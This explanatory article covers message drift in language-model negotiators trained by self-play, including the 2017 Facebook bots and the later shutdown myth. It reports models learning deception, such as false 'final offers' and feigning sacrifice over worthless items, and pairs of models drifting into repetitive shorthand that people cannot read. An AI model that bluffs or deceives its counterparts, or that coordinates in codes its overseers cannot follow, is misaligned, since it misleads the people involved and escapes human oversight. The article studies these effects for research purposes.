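# Message drift in language-model negotiators trained by self-play

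## Bargaining games and self-play training

Negotiating agents are programs that bargain on someone's behalf over a price, a contract or a division of goods. Many now run on large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Such an agent exchanges messages with the other party and eventually makes or accepts an offer. Developers can improve the agent by having the model bargain thousands of times, often against a copy of itself, scoring the deals, and adjusting the model so that it repeats whatever came before the good ones.

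The score depends only on the deal, not on the wording of the messages, so their form, meaning or use may change during training. This is called message drift. In 2017, two recurrent neural networks, an older and much smaller kind of language model, drifted away from English when both learned at once. Today's models start with far better English, and several groups have trained them to bargain for reward. To judge whether their messages became terse, repetitive or manipulative during training, readers need to know something about the games, the training methods and the partner each model practised against.

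### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game that much of this research uses. Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player also gets a private list of what one book, one hat and one ball are worth to them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every type of object is worth something to at least one player, and some objects are worth something to both, so the two players can never both score 10.

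The players then take turns writing whatever they like. When one signals that they have a deal, each separately enters the division he or she believes they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also end the game without a deal, which also scores zero.

Lewis and colleagues give an example of a game between a person and one of their trained models, with three books, three hats and one ball to divide. The person values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 1, for a total of 10. The model values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 1, also for a total of 10. The person opens by asking for the books and hats, and the model asks for the same items. After some back and forth, the person offers to take all the books and leave the rest, and the model accepts. The person scores 6 and the model 7. If they had failed to agree or had entered conflicting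 divisions, both would have scored 0.

The pool allows 32 divisions, some of them wasteful. If the person took two books and a hat, and the model took one book, two hats and the ball, they would score 5 and 6 respectively, each one point less than they actually got. Economists call a deal Pareto-optimal when neither side can gain without the other losing. Eight of the 32 divisions are Pareto-optimal, including the one the players found. Talk matters because neither side can see the other's values, and at least one of them has to find out that one prefers books and the other hats.

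Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues from crowd workers as a human baseline. The workers reached agreement in 80.1% of their games and averaged 6.0 points, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal. Messages in this game were short even between humans, averaging 7.6 words.

In a later version of the game, from *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), each player's reward is its own score plus λ times the other player's score, so λ sets how far their interests conflict. With λ = 0 this is the original game, and the deal above gives rewards of 6 and 7. With λ = 1 the players are full partners, and each receives 13. With λ = −1 they are pure rivals, and the same deal gives −1 and +1. The ending also changed slightly. The first player to submit a private proposal closes the conversation, and the other must then submit a proposal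 without seeing the first.

### Haggling over a price

In the other common game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the game with two private limits, *b*, the most the buyer will pay, and *s*, the least the seller will accept. A deal at price *p* gives the buyer *b* − *p* and the seller *p* − *s*. These gains add up to the surplus, *b* − *s*, and each side's share of it measures how well that side bargained.

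*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, which leaves a surplus of $32.76. A deal at $30 gives the buyer $26 of that, or 79%, and the seller the remaining $6.76. A deal at $56 would give the seller the whole surplus.

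Every price between the two limits is Pareto-optimal, because a dollar gained by one side is lost by the other. Unlike in games with several items, the parties cannot both gain by swapping books for hats. Messages can help them learn whether any deal is possible and can push the price up or down, but cannot increase the surplus. In about 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so there was no surplus and the right move was to walk away.

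Real contracts mix the two games. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) had models bargain over seven to ten terms at once. The parties want opposite things on some terms, as with a price, but differ in how much they care about others, so each can concede what matters less to it.

### Learning from the score

In each round of training, the model plays a batch of games, a program scores each game by fixed rules, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how likely it is to write each token) to make the choices made in high-scoring games more likely. Every token is a choice, but the reward is usually a single number given at the end of the game, so the algorithm cannot directly tell which sentence led to the deal. As a result, training can reinforce a stock pleasantry in a successful negotiation along with the offer that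 settled it.

REINFORCE is the oldest of the methods used here. In Lewis and colleagues' version, the token at position *t* of a dialogue of length *T* gets the weight γ^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − μ), where *r* is the learner's score, μ is the running average of earlier scores, and γ is 0.95. If the running average is 5 and a game ends with 7 points, the last token gets a weight of +2, and a token ten places earlier gets about 60% of that. If the game ends with 0 points, the last token gets a weight of −5, and everything the learner wrote becomes less likely.

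Filtered behaviour cloning trains a model on its own better games. Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, play 500 games against itself in each round and saved every game twice, once from each player's side. They kept the records that scored above the average and fine-tuned the model on them, which means they trained it further to reproduce them. They ran up to ten rounds. Bad games do no damage under this method because they are left out of the training. If the average were 6.5, the method would keep the 7-point player's record of the book-and-hat game and drop the 6-point player's, although both contain the same conversation. The threshold can also be very low. Before this training, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.4 points because few of its games ended in a valid agreement, so a record with a single point would pass.

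Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the learner attempt the same scenario several times and rates each attempt only against the others in that group, with no separate model to predict a good score. Liu and colleagues used 64 products per training step, with eight negotiations over each. If eight attempts at the cologne averaged a reward of 0.5, the $30 deal, worth 0.79, would become more likely, and an attempt that ended without a deal, worth 0, would become less likely. When a model plays both sides, one role may be easier than the other, so mixing roles in a group can skew the comparison. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), whose games include one in which players trade five types of resource, uses as a baseline a form of GRPO that compares attempts only within the same role.

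### Who the model practises against

All of these methods need an opponent, and the literature uses the word "self-play" for arrangements that differ a good deal.

When a model trains against a jointly updated copy of itself, both sides change as training proceeds. Liao and colleagues had two instances of GPT-3.5, with identical parameters but different prompts, play each other, and used the new model for both sides after each round of fine-tuning.

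A frozen copy starts as the same model as the learner but is not updated during training. Liu and colleagues used the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as buyer and seller, and trained only the buyer. Their software also intercepted any seller reply that broke the format or went below the seller's cost, so that the buyer could not profit from these errors. Lewis and colleagues describe the training in their 2017 experiment as self-play, but they also used a frozen partner, a model that had learned to imitate the human dialogues.

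Some negotiators are trained against a frozen outside model, which is a different system from the learner. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters against a fixed frontier model. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers built on four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 against OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of the scenarios and GPT-5.5 in the rest.

Only joint updating is self-play in the strict sense. This matters for drift because a frozen partner interprets messages the same way throughout training, while a copy that learns can change both how it interprets messages and how it writes them at once. Results from frozen partners therefore give only indirect evidence about what happens when both sides adapt, a case Tabacof and Joglekar say they did not test.

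### Messages, formal offers and hidden reasoning

A negotiator's output has up to three parts. The message is the natural-language text that one side sends to the other. The formal offer is a structured proposal or acceptance that the game software can read and score. Hidden reasoning is text that the model writes for its own use before it acts, which the software removes before the other side's turn.

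Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. They did this because a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and no program can reliably tell which. On every turn, Liu and colleagues ask for some reasoning, a line of dialogue and an action, such as an offer to buy at $35. The studies differ in what the partner sees and in what the reward is based on.

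| Study | Partner in training | What the partner receives | What the reward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Frozen copy | Messages | The two final choices, if they match |
| Liao and colleagues | Jointly updated copy | Messages | The two private proposals, if they match |
| Liu and colleagues | Frozen copy | Messages and formal offers | The final price, with a penalty for broken format or an offer over budget |
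| Bergemann and colleagues | Frozen outside model | Messages and formal offers | Rule-based measures taken from the negotiation record |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Frozen outside models | Messages and a running list of the terms named so far | The final list of terms, with small penalties for malformed turns and long games |

None of these rewards depends directly on what a message says, so a message can raise the reward only by changing what the partner does next. The length penalty in Tabacof and Joglekar's reward counts rounds rather than words. It starts after nine of the twelve rounds and subtracts at most 0.05, while the deal contributes between 0 and 1.

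Factors other than the reward can still affect the wording. Liu and colleagues instruct both negotiators to speak concisely and avoid repeating sentences, and they cap each response at 300 tokens during training. A short message from their buyer may partly reflect those instructions as well as the pursuit of a better price.

### Cheap talk

Economists call messages like these cheap talk because sending them is free and they bind nobody. Under the rules, only the formal offer has consequences. A buyer with $56 to spend can write that $30 is all it has and still offer $40 on the next turn.

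Cheap talk can be useful when the two sides have some interests in common. Liao and colleagues cite Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) for the point that communication is of no use between fully rational players in a two-player game of pure rivalry. If anything that helps the sender must hurt the receiver, the receiver does best to ignore whatever the sender would like it to believe. The original Deal or No Deal game lies between rivalry and partnership. In the game of three books, three hats and a ball, the person gains by saying truthfully that books matter most, because that leads to scores of 6 and 7 instead of 5 and 6. In the same conversation, the person would also gain by exaggerating how much the ball matters, because winning the ball as well would change the scores from 6 and 7 to 7 and 6.

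The rules define what it means to enter three hats in the final choice, but they do not require the word "hats" in a message to refer to hats. If two copies of a model came to write "ball" whenever they meant hats, and each understood the other, they would enter matching choices and score the same points as if they had written "hats".

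## What counts as message drift and how it is measured

Message drift can change what words mean or break the grammar, and either can happen without the other. For example, two copies of a model might write "ball" when they mean hats, while every sentence they send is still grammatical. A test that detects one of these changes can miss the other, so each needs its own definition.

### Four kinds of drift

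*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic types. It studies a guessing game, not a negotiation. A speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes. The speaker knows which one is the target and writes a message, which the listener uses to pick the target. Both earn a reward if the listener is right. The speaker began as a caption-writing model, and in the main experiments the listener learned at the same time as the speaker.

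Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. One speaker, trained on the reward with no constraint to keep its messages in English, wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Another wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent" (Mike and Jenny are the characters in the scenes).

Semantic drift is a change in what words literally mean. One speaker produced "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground.

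Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the trained partners take a message to convey and what a person would take it to convey. In one game the speaker's message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess which one was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The two models had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. To check that pragmatic drift can happen without other kinds of drift, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. When training left both sides' image-processing networks unchanged, people picked the correct scene 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also changed those networks, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%, although every message was still an accurate caption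 written by a person.

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) sets an exact threshold for when a message's meaning has changed. In the paper's simplest game, an instructor sends "push red" or "push blue" and an executor presses a button. "Push red" keeps its meaning as long as the executor responds by pressing red with a probability above one half, and has drifted if training takes that probability below one half. As with "ball" for hats, the pair loses no reward if both sides switch. The threshold is lenient, though. An executor that went from pressing red 95% of the time to 55% would not count as having drifted, even though it would be too unreliable for a person to want to use.

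In a bargaining game, "hats hats me me" would be structural drift, and using "ball" to mean hats would be semantic drift. Pragmatic drift might be two particular copies of the model coming to use a remark such as "let's be fair about this" to signal that the sender places no value on the ball.

A fourth kind, narrowing, falls outside this scheme. The messages grow shorter or more formulaic, but the English stays correct and the words keep their meanings, so a stranger could still bargain with the model.

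### Changes that look like drift

Training is supposed to change how a model bargains, and a new strategy requires different wording. The buyer in the experiment by Liu and colleagues tended to open with an offer close to its whole budget before training, but it soon learned to open lower. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the share of messages with phrases such as "firm" or "final offer" rose from 2% to 43% in a job-interview game. Any reader would understand these messages as the sender's partner does, so the change is in strategy. A researcher could test this by prompting the starting model to bargain just as firmly and comparing the wording. Any remaining difference would be a better candidate for drift.

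Learning the rules also changes the text that models write. Before training, the GPT-3.5 negotiators of Liao and colleagues made errors, such as sending a message and a proposal at once, in 14% of games with the original scoring and 56% of fully cooperative games. After training, they made errors in less than 1% of games. In games against people under the original scoring, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29, but it was −0.04 among games that ended in a valid deal, so the models had mostly learned to finish the game.

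The untrained models also invented items that were not in the pool. A model that stops offering them uses fewer distinct words and produces less varied text, which would look like narrowing from the totals alone.

### Hard cases

Whether a message counts as drift depends on the baseline, so a claim of drift has to name one. For example, "2 hats mine, deal?" has no verb and is ungrammatical by the standard of edited prose, but people who haggle by text write like this. One person accepted a deal from a model trained by Lewis and colleagues with "Ok, deal". The first message shows no structural drift compared with human negotiators, but it does show narrowing compared with a chat model that used to write three polite sentences.

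Suppose a model writes "I'd be happy with just the ball" and then claims the hats. This could be semantic drift or a bluff, and the partner's entry shows which it is, because a bluff works only on a partner that takes the words in their ordinary sense. If the partner's entry leaves the hats to the sender in game after game, the two share a new meaning. If the partner leaves the ball instead, the entries conflict and both score zero.

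Using the same correct opening in every game counts only as narrowing, and only if the starting model varied its openings. Many chat models already use stock pleasantries before they are trained to bargain.

A seller who calls $50 its "final offer" and takes $45 on the next turn has made a false statement in plain English. This is deception and should be counted separately from drift, because the bluff depends on the phrase's ordinary meaning. If both sides are learning, a buyer that meets enough false final offers will learn to ignore them, and the phrase may come to mean "my current offer" between the two models. A person who took the phrase literally would walk away from a deal that was still open. Training against a frozen buyer can produce the bluff but not a new meaning that both sides share.

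### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the scoring model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, the perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*). A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Researchers can score the negotiator's messages with a model trained on human text, or score human messages with the negotiator. Lewis and colleagues scored human messages, so their perplexity figures measure how well each negotiator predicts people, and only indirectly how closely its own messages resemble English. On held-out test games, perplexity was 5.47 for the model trained only to imitate people and 5.86 for the model further trained on reward.

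The natural logarithms of the two perplexities are 1.699 and 1.768, a difference of about 0.07 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). This means the reward-trained model gave each human token about 7% less probability on average. Over a human message of 7.6 words, counting each word as one token, the difference adds up to 0.52 nats, so the reward-trained model gave a typical human message about 0.6 times the probability that the imitation model did, which is a mild shift. Lewis and colleagues also had each model rank the real human reply among 2,083 human messages, and the reward-trained model did very slightly better, with an average rank of 517.6 against 521.8.

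They caution that the rise in perplexity need not mean worse language and "may also indicate different strategic decisions about what to say". A model that has learned to hold out for more gives "deal" a lower probability at the moments when people would settle. This raises its perplexity on human dialogues even if its English is as good as before.

Scoring the negotiator's own messages has other problems. Lazaridou and colleagues scored each message by its total log probability under a language model that had not seen the picture. The table lists this score alongside how often the trained listener and human listeners picked the right scene on the harder picture pairs.

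| Speaker | Log probability of its messages | Trained listener correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only, no reward | −8.63 | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training, no KL penalty | −442.00 | 82% | 62% |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | −11.75 | 79% | 69% |
| Reward and captioning trained together, equal weights | −10.68 | 90% | 69% |
| Reward only chooses among the captioner's sentences | −10.02 | 83% | 86% |

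The collapse into "camping camping" is obvious from its log probability of −442, though part of that comes from length, since every extra token lowers the total. Smaller differences are much less informative. The last two speakers have almost the same log probability, but people understood one of them far better. The speaker that people understood best also scored slightly worse than the plain captioner, because it chose less predictable sentences that distinguished the scenes.

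Narrowing to stock phrases can even improve the score, since a model trained on human text assigns them high probability. The score also depends on which model computes it. One trained on crowd workers' haggling would assign low probability to a chat model's careful paragraphs, and one trained on edited prose would assign low probability to "2 hats mine, deal?"

To measure semantic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues scored messages with a model that could see the target scene, and counted the words and three-word sequences that each message shared with human captions of the scene. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reports that other researchers have used BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text. These tests work poorly for bargaining, where there is no picture to describe and no single right sentence to compare with.

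### Length and vocabulary

Message length is the number of words or tokens in one message. Dialogue length is the number of turns, or the total words, in one game. The two can change independently. One of the 31-billion-parameter sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained finished games in 7.3 turns on average, compared with 10.3 for its starting model. It also named contract terms in its first turn in 99.7% of games, up from 26.0%. Its games probably became shorter because it proposed more at the start, which is a change of strategy.

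Measures of message length have to exclude hidden reasoning. The trained negotiators in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* generated substantially fewer tokens per turn in total but sent longer messages to the other side. Counting all generated tokens would give the false impression that their messages had become shorter.

The number of distinct words in a sample depends on the sample's length. If a model uses word *w* with probability *p_w* each time it writes a word, the expected number of distinct words in a sample of *N* words is the sum over all *w* of 1 − (1 − *p_w*)^*N*, which shrinks as *N* does. Suppose a model has 1,000 rare words and uses each about once in 50,000 words. Over 500 games of 100 words each, about 632 of the rare words will appear. If the games shrink to 40 words each, only about 330 will appear, even though the model's word probabilities have not changed.

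Liao and colleagues counted distinct words over 500 games from each round of training. Dialogues under the original scoring got shorter over those rounds, so some of the fall they saw would have happened even if the vocabulary had not changed. Comparing samples of equal size, such as the first 20,000 words from each round, removes this effect.

*SCARCE* (2026) tracks the private reasoning of language-model negotiators across four successive stages of a run. The share of vocabulary that was new fell from about 50% to about 12%, while similarity in words and three-word sequences stayed high and flat. The share of new vocabulary tends to fall for any writer as the stock of words already used grows, so the drop alone doesn't show that the language collapsed. The similarity scores suggest that the phrasing hardly changed.

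### Repetition

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and n-gram entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its text over different sequences. If sequence *g* makes up a share *p_g* of the text, the entropy is −Σ *p_g* log₂ *p_g*. Four opening phrases used equally often give 2 bits. If one of them opens 70% of the games and the others 10% each, entropy drops to about 1.36 bits. Small samples push the estimate down, so shorter dialogues distort this measure too. Garbled text can push it up, so high entropy doesn't guarantee good English. Low entropy can even be desirable in research on artificial languages, where Brandizzi describes it as evidence that a speaker uses the same message consistently for the same input.

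The share of messages with the same opening is a cruder measure, but it is easier to interpret. In one small seller model that Tabacof and Joglekar trained at a high learning rate, 53.4% of turns began with "I appreciate". The starting model already began 16.1% of its turns that way, so the measure needs a baseline. The result also depends on how many words count as an opening, and the measure misses models that repeat themselves in the middle of a message or alternate between two stock phrases. Tabacof and Joglekar added their style checks after seeing the results, which is reasonable for finding a problem but gives a weak estimate of how common it is.

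### Distance from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of ln(π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)) over text *x* that the trained model writes, where π(*x*) and π₀(*x*) are the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to that text. Unlike the measures above, it needs no human text, and many training programs log it automatically.

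However, KL divergence adds up all changes, whether in prices, format or wording, and it can make a change that readers notice at once look small. A rise from 16.1% to 53.4% in the share of turns that begin "I appreciate" contributes 0.534 × ln(0.534 / 0.161) + 0.466 × ln(0.466 / 0.839), or about 0.37 nats per turn, which is less than 0.01 nats per token in a 50-token turn. Among the sellers trained by Tabacof and Joglekar, one with a KL of 0.437 passed all four checks set in advance, while one with 0.313 failed three.

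### Statements that contradict the game

Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 mark each message or proposal that contained a lie about an item's value, proposed an impossible division, or contradicted what the players had agreed. The marked share fell from 27% to 6% under the original scoring and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative game. They also labelled 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 92. That is good agreement for measuring a rate of 27%, but at 4% or 6% the labelling errors could be as large as the rate itself.

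The count includes both a lie about the ball and an invented fourth hat, though the lie may be a tactic and the hat is a mistake. It also misses deception that involves no false statement. For example, a model trained by Lewis and colleagues asked for books that were worth nothing to it, then later gave them up as if that were a sacrifice.

A falling rate is also some evidence against semantic drift, though the measure was not designed to detect it. GPT-4 reads messages as ordinary English, so if two copies had come to write "ball" for hats, their proposals would seem to contradict their conversations and the rate would rise.

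### Self-play against cross-play

The usual proxy for pragmatic drift is the trained pair's score minus the score with a partner from outside training. In the table above, the speaker trained on both reward and captioning has a gap of 21 percentage points, and the plain captioner has almost none.

A seller's score against an outside partner can also depend on how tough a bargainer that partner is. Tabacof and Joglekar tested their sellers against one buyer from the same model family as the training buyers and one from another family. The seller that kept writing "I appreciate" scored 0.175 higher against the buyer from the training family. Its starting model already scored 0.051 higher against that buyer, so only the remaining 0.124 can reflect training. Human partners also make mistakes of their own. Liao and colleagues saw some lose deals because they had not read long messages to the end.

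A gap between self-play and play with people can also come from the formal offer. In the purely competitive version of the game, the model learned to enter what the other player should receive instead of its own share. Its copy did the same, so their proposals matched, but about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without agreement. Because the misunderstanding was in the private proposals, it could have happened without any change in the messages.

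Jacob and colleagues tested meaning more directly, in a strategy game where an instructor tells an executor which army units to build. They gave trained executors instructions that named a unit and counted the units each executor built. Some executors built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, a misreading that helped them because spearmen were slightly stronger in that game. A negotiation researcher could tally the items named in messages against the items in formal offers. But the instructor and executor were on the same side and had no reason to bluff, whereas in bargaining a mismatch may be a lie, so the researcher would also have to measure what the partner understood.

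## The 2017 recurrent-network negotiators that left English

The best-known case of message drift in bargaining comes from a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI research lab and the Georgia Institute of Technology. When two models learned at the same time, their messages stopped being readable English. The published scores come from a second version, in which one model learned against a frozen partner and its messages stayed readable. Popular accounts usually merge the two versions.

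### Learning English from haggling

The networks started with no English and learned it only from the 5,808 crowd-worker dialogues. These averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, for a total of about 290,000 words, or roughly three novels. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, counted 2,719 distinct words in the same dialogues. Lewis and colleagues reduced this vocabulary by replacing every word that occurred fewer than 20 times with a single "unknown" marker.

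The model combined four gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a fixed-length list of numbers. The GRU that read and wrote the conversation kept only 128 numbers. A smaller one read the item counts and the player's private values. The other two reread the finished conversation, one forwards and one backwards, so that the model could enter its division of the items.

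Lewis and colleagues turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each worker's side, with markers showing which messages that worker had written and which they had read. The network learned to predict every word of the dialogue, including the partner's, and then the final division. They held out 526 dialogues for testing.

The trained model wrote fluent messages but bargained badly. In *Deal of No Deal*, the slides for a talk at Stanford University, Lewis gives the example of an opponent who writes "I'll take everything" and gets the reply "Sounds good to me!" One reason is that there are fewer ways to agree than to make a counter-offer. Suppose people accept a certain offer 40% of the time, nearly always with "ok, deal", and counter it 60% of the time in a hundred different wordings. "Ok, deal" is by far the most likely single message, even though most people make a counter-offer.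 Lewis and colleagues also doubled the network's score for each word before sampling, which turns a 2-to-1 preference between two words into 4 to 1 and favours stock replies even more.

### Reward training against a frozen partner

To make the model bargain for points, Lewis and colleagues applied REINFORCE to 4,086 simulated conversations with a frozen copy of the imitation model.

Throughout reward training, the learner also received one supervised update after every four reward updates. Each supervised update adjusted its parameters to better predict 16 examples from the human English dialogues, as in its earlier supervised training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was five times as high for these updates as for the reward updates. If each conversation produced one reward update, the learner received about 1,020 supervised updates, or roughly one and a half passes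 through the human training data.

Lewis and colleagues also tested a planning method they call dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, the model drafts ten candidates. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' words itself, and averages the points it would get. It then sends the candidate with the highest average. In the paper's example, the other side offers one book and wants everything else. Accepting leads to 2 points in both simulated endings. Refusing and demanding all three hats leads to 9 points in one ending and 6 in the other, an average of 7.5, so the model refuses.

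Look-ahead does not change the model's parameters. It only selects among sentences the model would already write, much as the reward in the picture game only affected which ready-made caption the speaker chose.

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the model on new scenarios against the imitation model. The average scores include games without a deal.

| Agent | Its average score | Imitation model's score | Games that ended in a deal | Pareto-optimal share of deals |
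|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Look-ahead only | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Reward training and look-ahead | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points and lowered its opponent's by 1.3, so most of the gain came from the opponent's share. Look-ahead alone raised the agent's score by 1.9 points and lowered the opponent's by only 0.4. Combining the two produced the largest lead, 8.3 to 4.2, and the highest proportion of efficient deals.

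These scores overstate the reward-trained agents' negotiating ability, because the opponent in the test was the same model they had practised against. That opponent also gave in easily, and the agents' advantage was much smaller against people.

The published agents moved somewhat away from human wording. Reward training raised perplexity only mildly, but look-ahead had a larger effect on which messages the model preferred. The real human reply ranked 522nd on average under the imitation model and 844th with look-ahead. Because look-ahead doesn't change the model's word probabilities, this drop reflects a change in what the model chose to say, not a loss of English.

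### When both models learned

Lewis and colleagues write that they kept the partner fixed because "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". That sentence is their only explanation of the jointly updated version. They publish no perplexity, score or agreement rate for it, and they don't say how many runs drifted or how quickly.

The missing details matter because the published agents had two safeguards, and nobody reported what happened with only one in place. Lewis's slides list the safeguards, "Fix one model" and "Interleave supervised updates", as ways to keep the language human-like. Two models updated together might have stayed close to English, or drifted more slowly, if they had kept training on human dialogues. A single model trained against a frozen partner, with no human dialogues mixed in, might have drifted too.

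Lewis later told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that in "some initial experiments" the models earned rewards only for reaching their goal and not for good English, and that their use of words changed after thousands of conversations. This doesn't settle the cause, because he emphasized the reward while the paper emphasizes updating both models together. Both explanations could be true of the same runs, if those runs updated both models and didn't reward good English.

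He and colleagues cite the experiment to support the claim that reinforcement learning often makes a negotiator's messages ungrammatical, but they don't mention that the partner was also learning when this happened. Lewis's slides partly support the claim by listing "Diverges from human language" as a general drawback of reinforcement learning, next to its sensitivity to training settings. But the published reward-trained agents could still hold conversations with people, so the experiment is better evidence about updating both agents together without safeguards than about reward training in general.

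Self-play could also go wrong while the models still wrote good English. Another of Lewis's slides shows two models deadlocked over a set of hats, with one calling its terms a "final offer" and the other insisting that it needs all three. The same kind of training can change a model's wording or make its strategy fail, and a researcher who looked only for odd sentences would miss the deadlock.

### Whether the repetition carried meaning

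The best public evidence of the drift is a single conversation. In the version on Lewis's slides, one model opens with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. The other replies "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". The first then writes "you i everything else" and more full stops, and the second answers "balls have a ball to me to me", again with many repeats.

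The Atlantic printed a longer version of the exchange on 20 June 2017, with the models labelled Bob and Alice. The Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces all twelve messages. Each of Bob's messages uses "i" one to five times, and Alice's alternate between zero balls and one ball.

The negotiators' departure from English is structural drift rather than a newly invented vocabulary, because the network could only choose from words it had learned from the human dialogues. The models kept phrases that are natural in a game about dividing objects, such as "everything else", but lost the grammar around them.

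Alice's "balls have zero to me" makes a little more sense as an offer than as a statement that the balls are worth nothing to her. A player's private values stay fixed for the whole game, but her next message replaces "zero" with "a ball". Read as offers, the messages give Alice no balls, then one ball, then none again. This is guesswork, since neither version of the transcript includes the pool of items, either model's private values or the final division.

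The repeats of "to me" probably carried little information. In the longer version, four of Alice's six messages are about 20 words long and end on the word "to". A finished message would be unlikely to end there, so a length limit most likely cut these four off. If so, the number of repeats depended on the limit, not on the number of balls.

Bob's "i" is a better candidate for a code because the number of repetitions changes from message to message. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave an interviewer a hypothetical example of such a code, in which saying "the" five times would mean wanting five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, goes further and translates one of Bob's messages as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". That message contains "i" three times after the word "can", but Kahn gives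 no evidence that Bob ended up with three of any item. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language* quotes Batra's warning that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages".

The strongest evidence that the messages had some meaning comes from people who had seen more of the data. A spokesperson for the lab told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful deals. Lewis told Snopes that "in some sense" the models had a simple language that people found hard to understand. Neither gave an agreement rate, which is needed to judge how well the models coordinated. With a pool that allows 32 divisions, two models entering divisions at random would match about once in 32 games. An agreement rate of 80% would show that the models had some way of coordinating, while a rate of 5% would show very little.

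Even a high rate would not show which parts of the messages the models relied on. The part of the network that entered the final division took the whole conversation as input, and it could have used a crude cue, such as which side had written "everything else". Two models' divisions could also match without any exchange of information if, for example, both models always gave the balls to whichever of them spoke first.

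A researcher with the models could have tested this by deleting some of the repeats from a message and checking whether the partner's choice changed. Comparing how many times Bob wrote "i" with how many items he received, over a few thousand games, would have tested the counting theory too. Lewis and colleagues published no such tests, understandably, since they wanted a bot that could bargain with people and regarded the drift as an obstacle. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, thought the system probably didn't resemble a human language but said there was "not enough information available to tell".

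### The story of the shutdown

The idea that the bots had their own language came partly from the lab. Lewis and colleagues wrote only of "divergence from human language", but when Facebook announced the work on its engineering blog on 14 June 2017, it added that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". It also explained that the researchers had used a fixed partner to avoid this.

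The earliest coverage contained little about drift. Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* focused on bluffing and described the bots as speaking grammatical English. According to Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), The Atlantic had within two days picked out what it called "a buried line" about the language. The transcript followed on 20 June.

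In mid-July the magazine Fast Company printed part of the exchange and quoted Batra as saying "there was no reward to sticking to English language". It also reported, correctly, that the researchers had chosen not to let the private language develop. The day after the article appeared, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened human civilisation. Snopes suggests that the timing helped the chatbot story, which grew more sinister as more outlets repeated it.

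By the end of the month, news outlets were reporting the researchers' choice as an emergency. Quartz cites a headline from the technology site BGR, "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". Gizmodo found a British tabloid quoting a robotics professor who thought similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots. On 1 August the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph all ran alarming versions of the story, and The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) traces them all to the June blog post.

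Batra objected to the coverage in a post on 31 July, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017). "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. He said the researchers had noticed in some experiments that the models weren't using English words as people do, so they ended those experiments and changed the training method. He added that if this counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher does it each time they stop a job on a machine.

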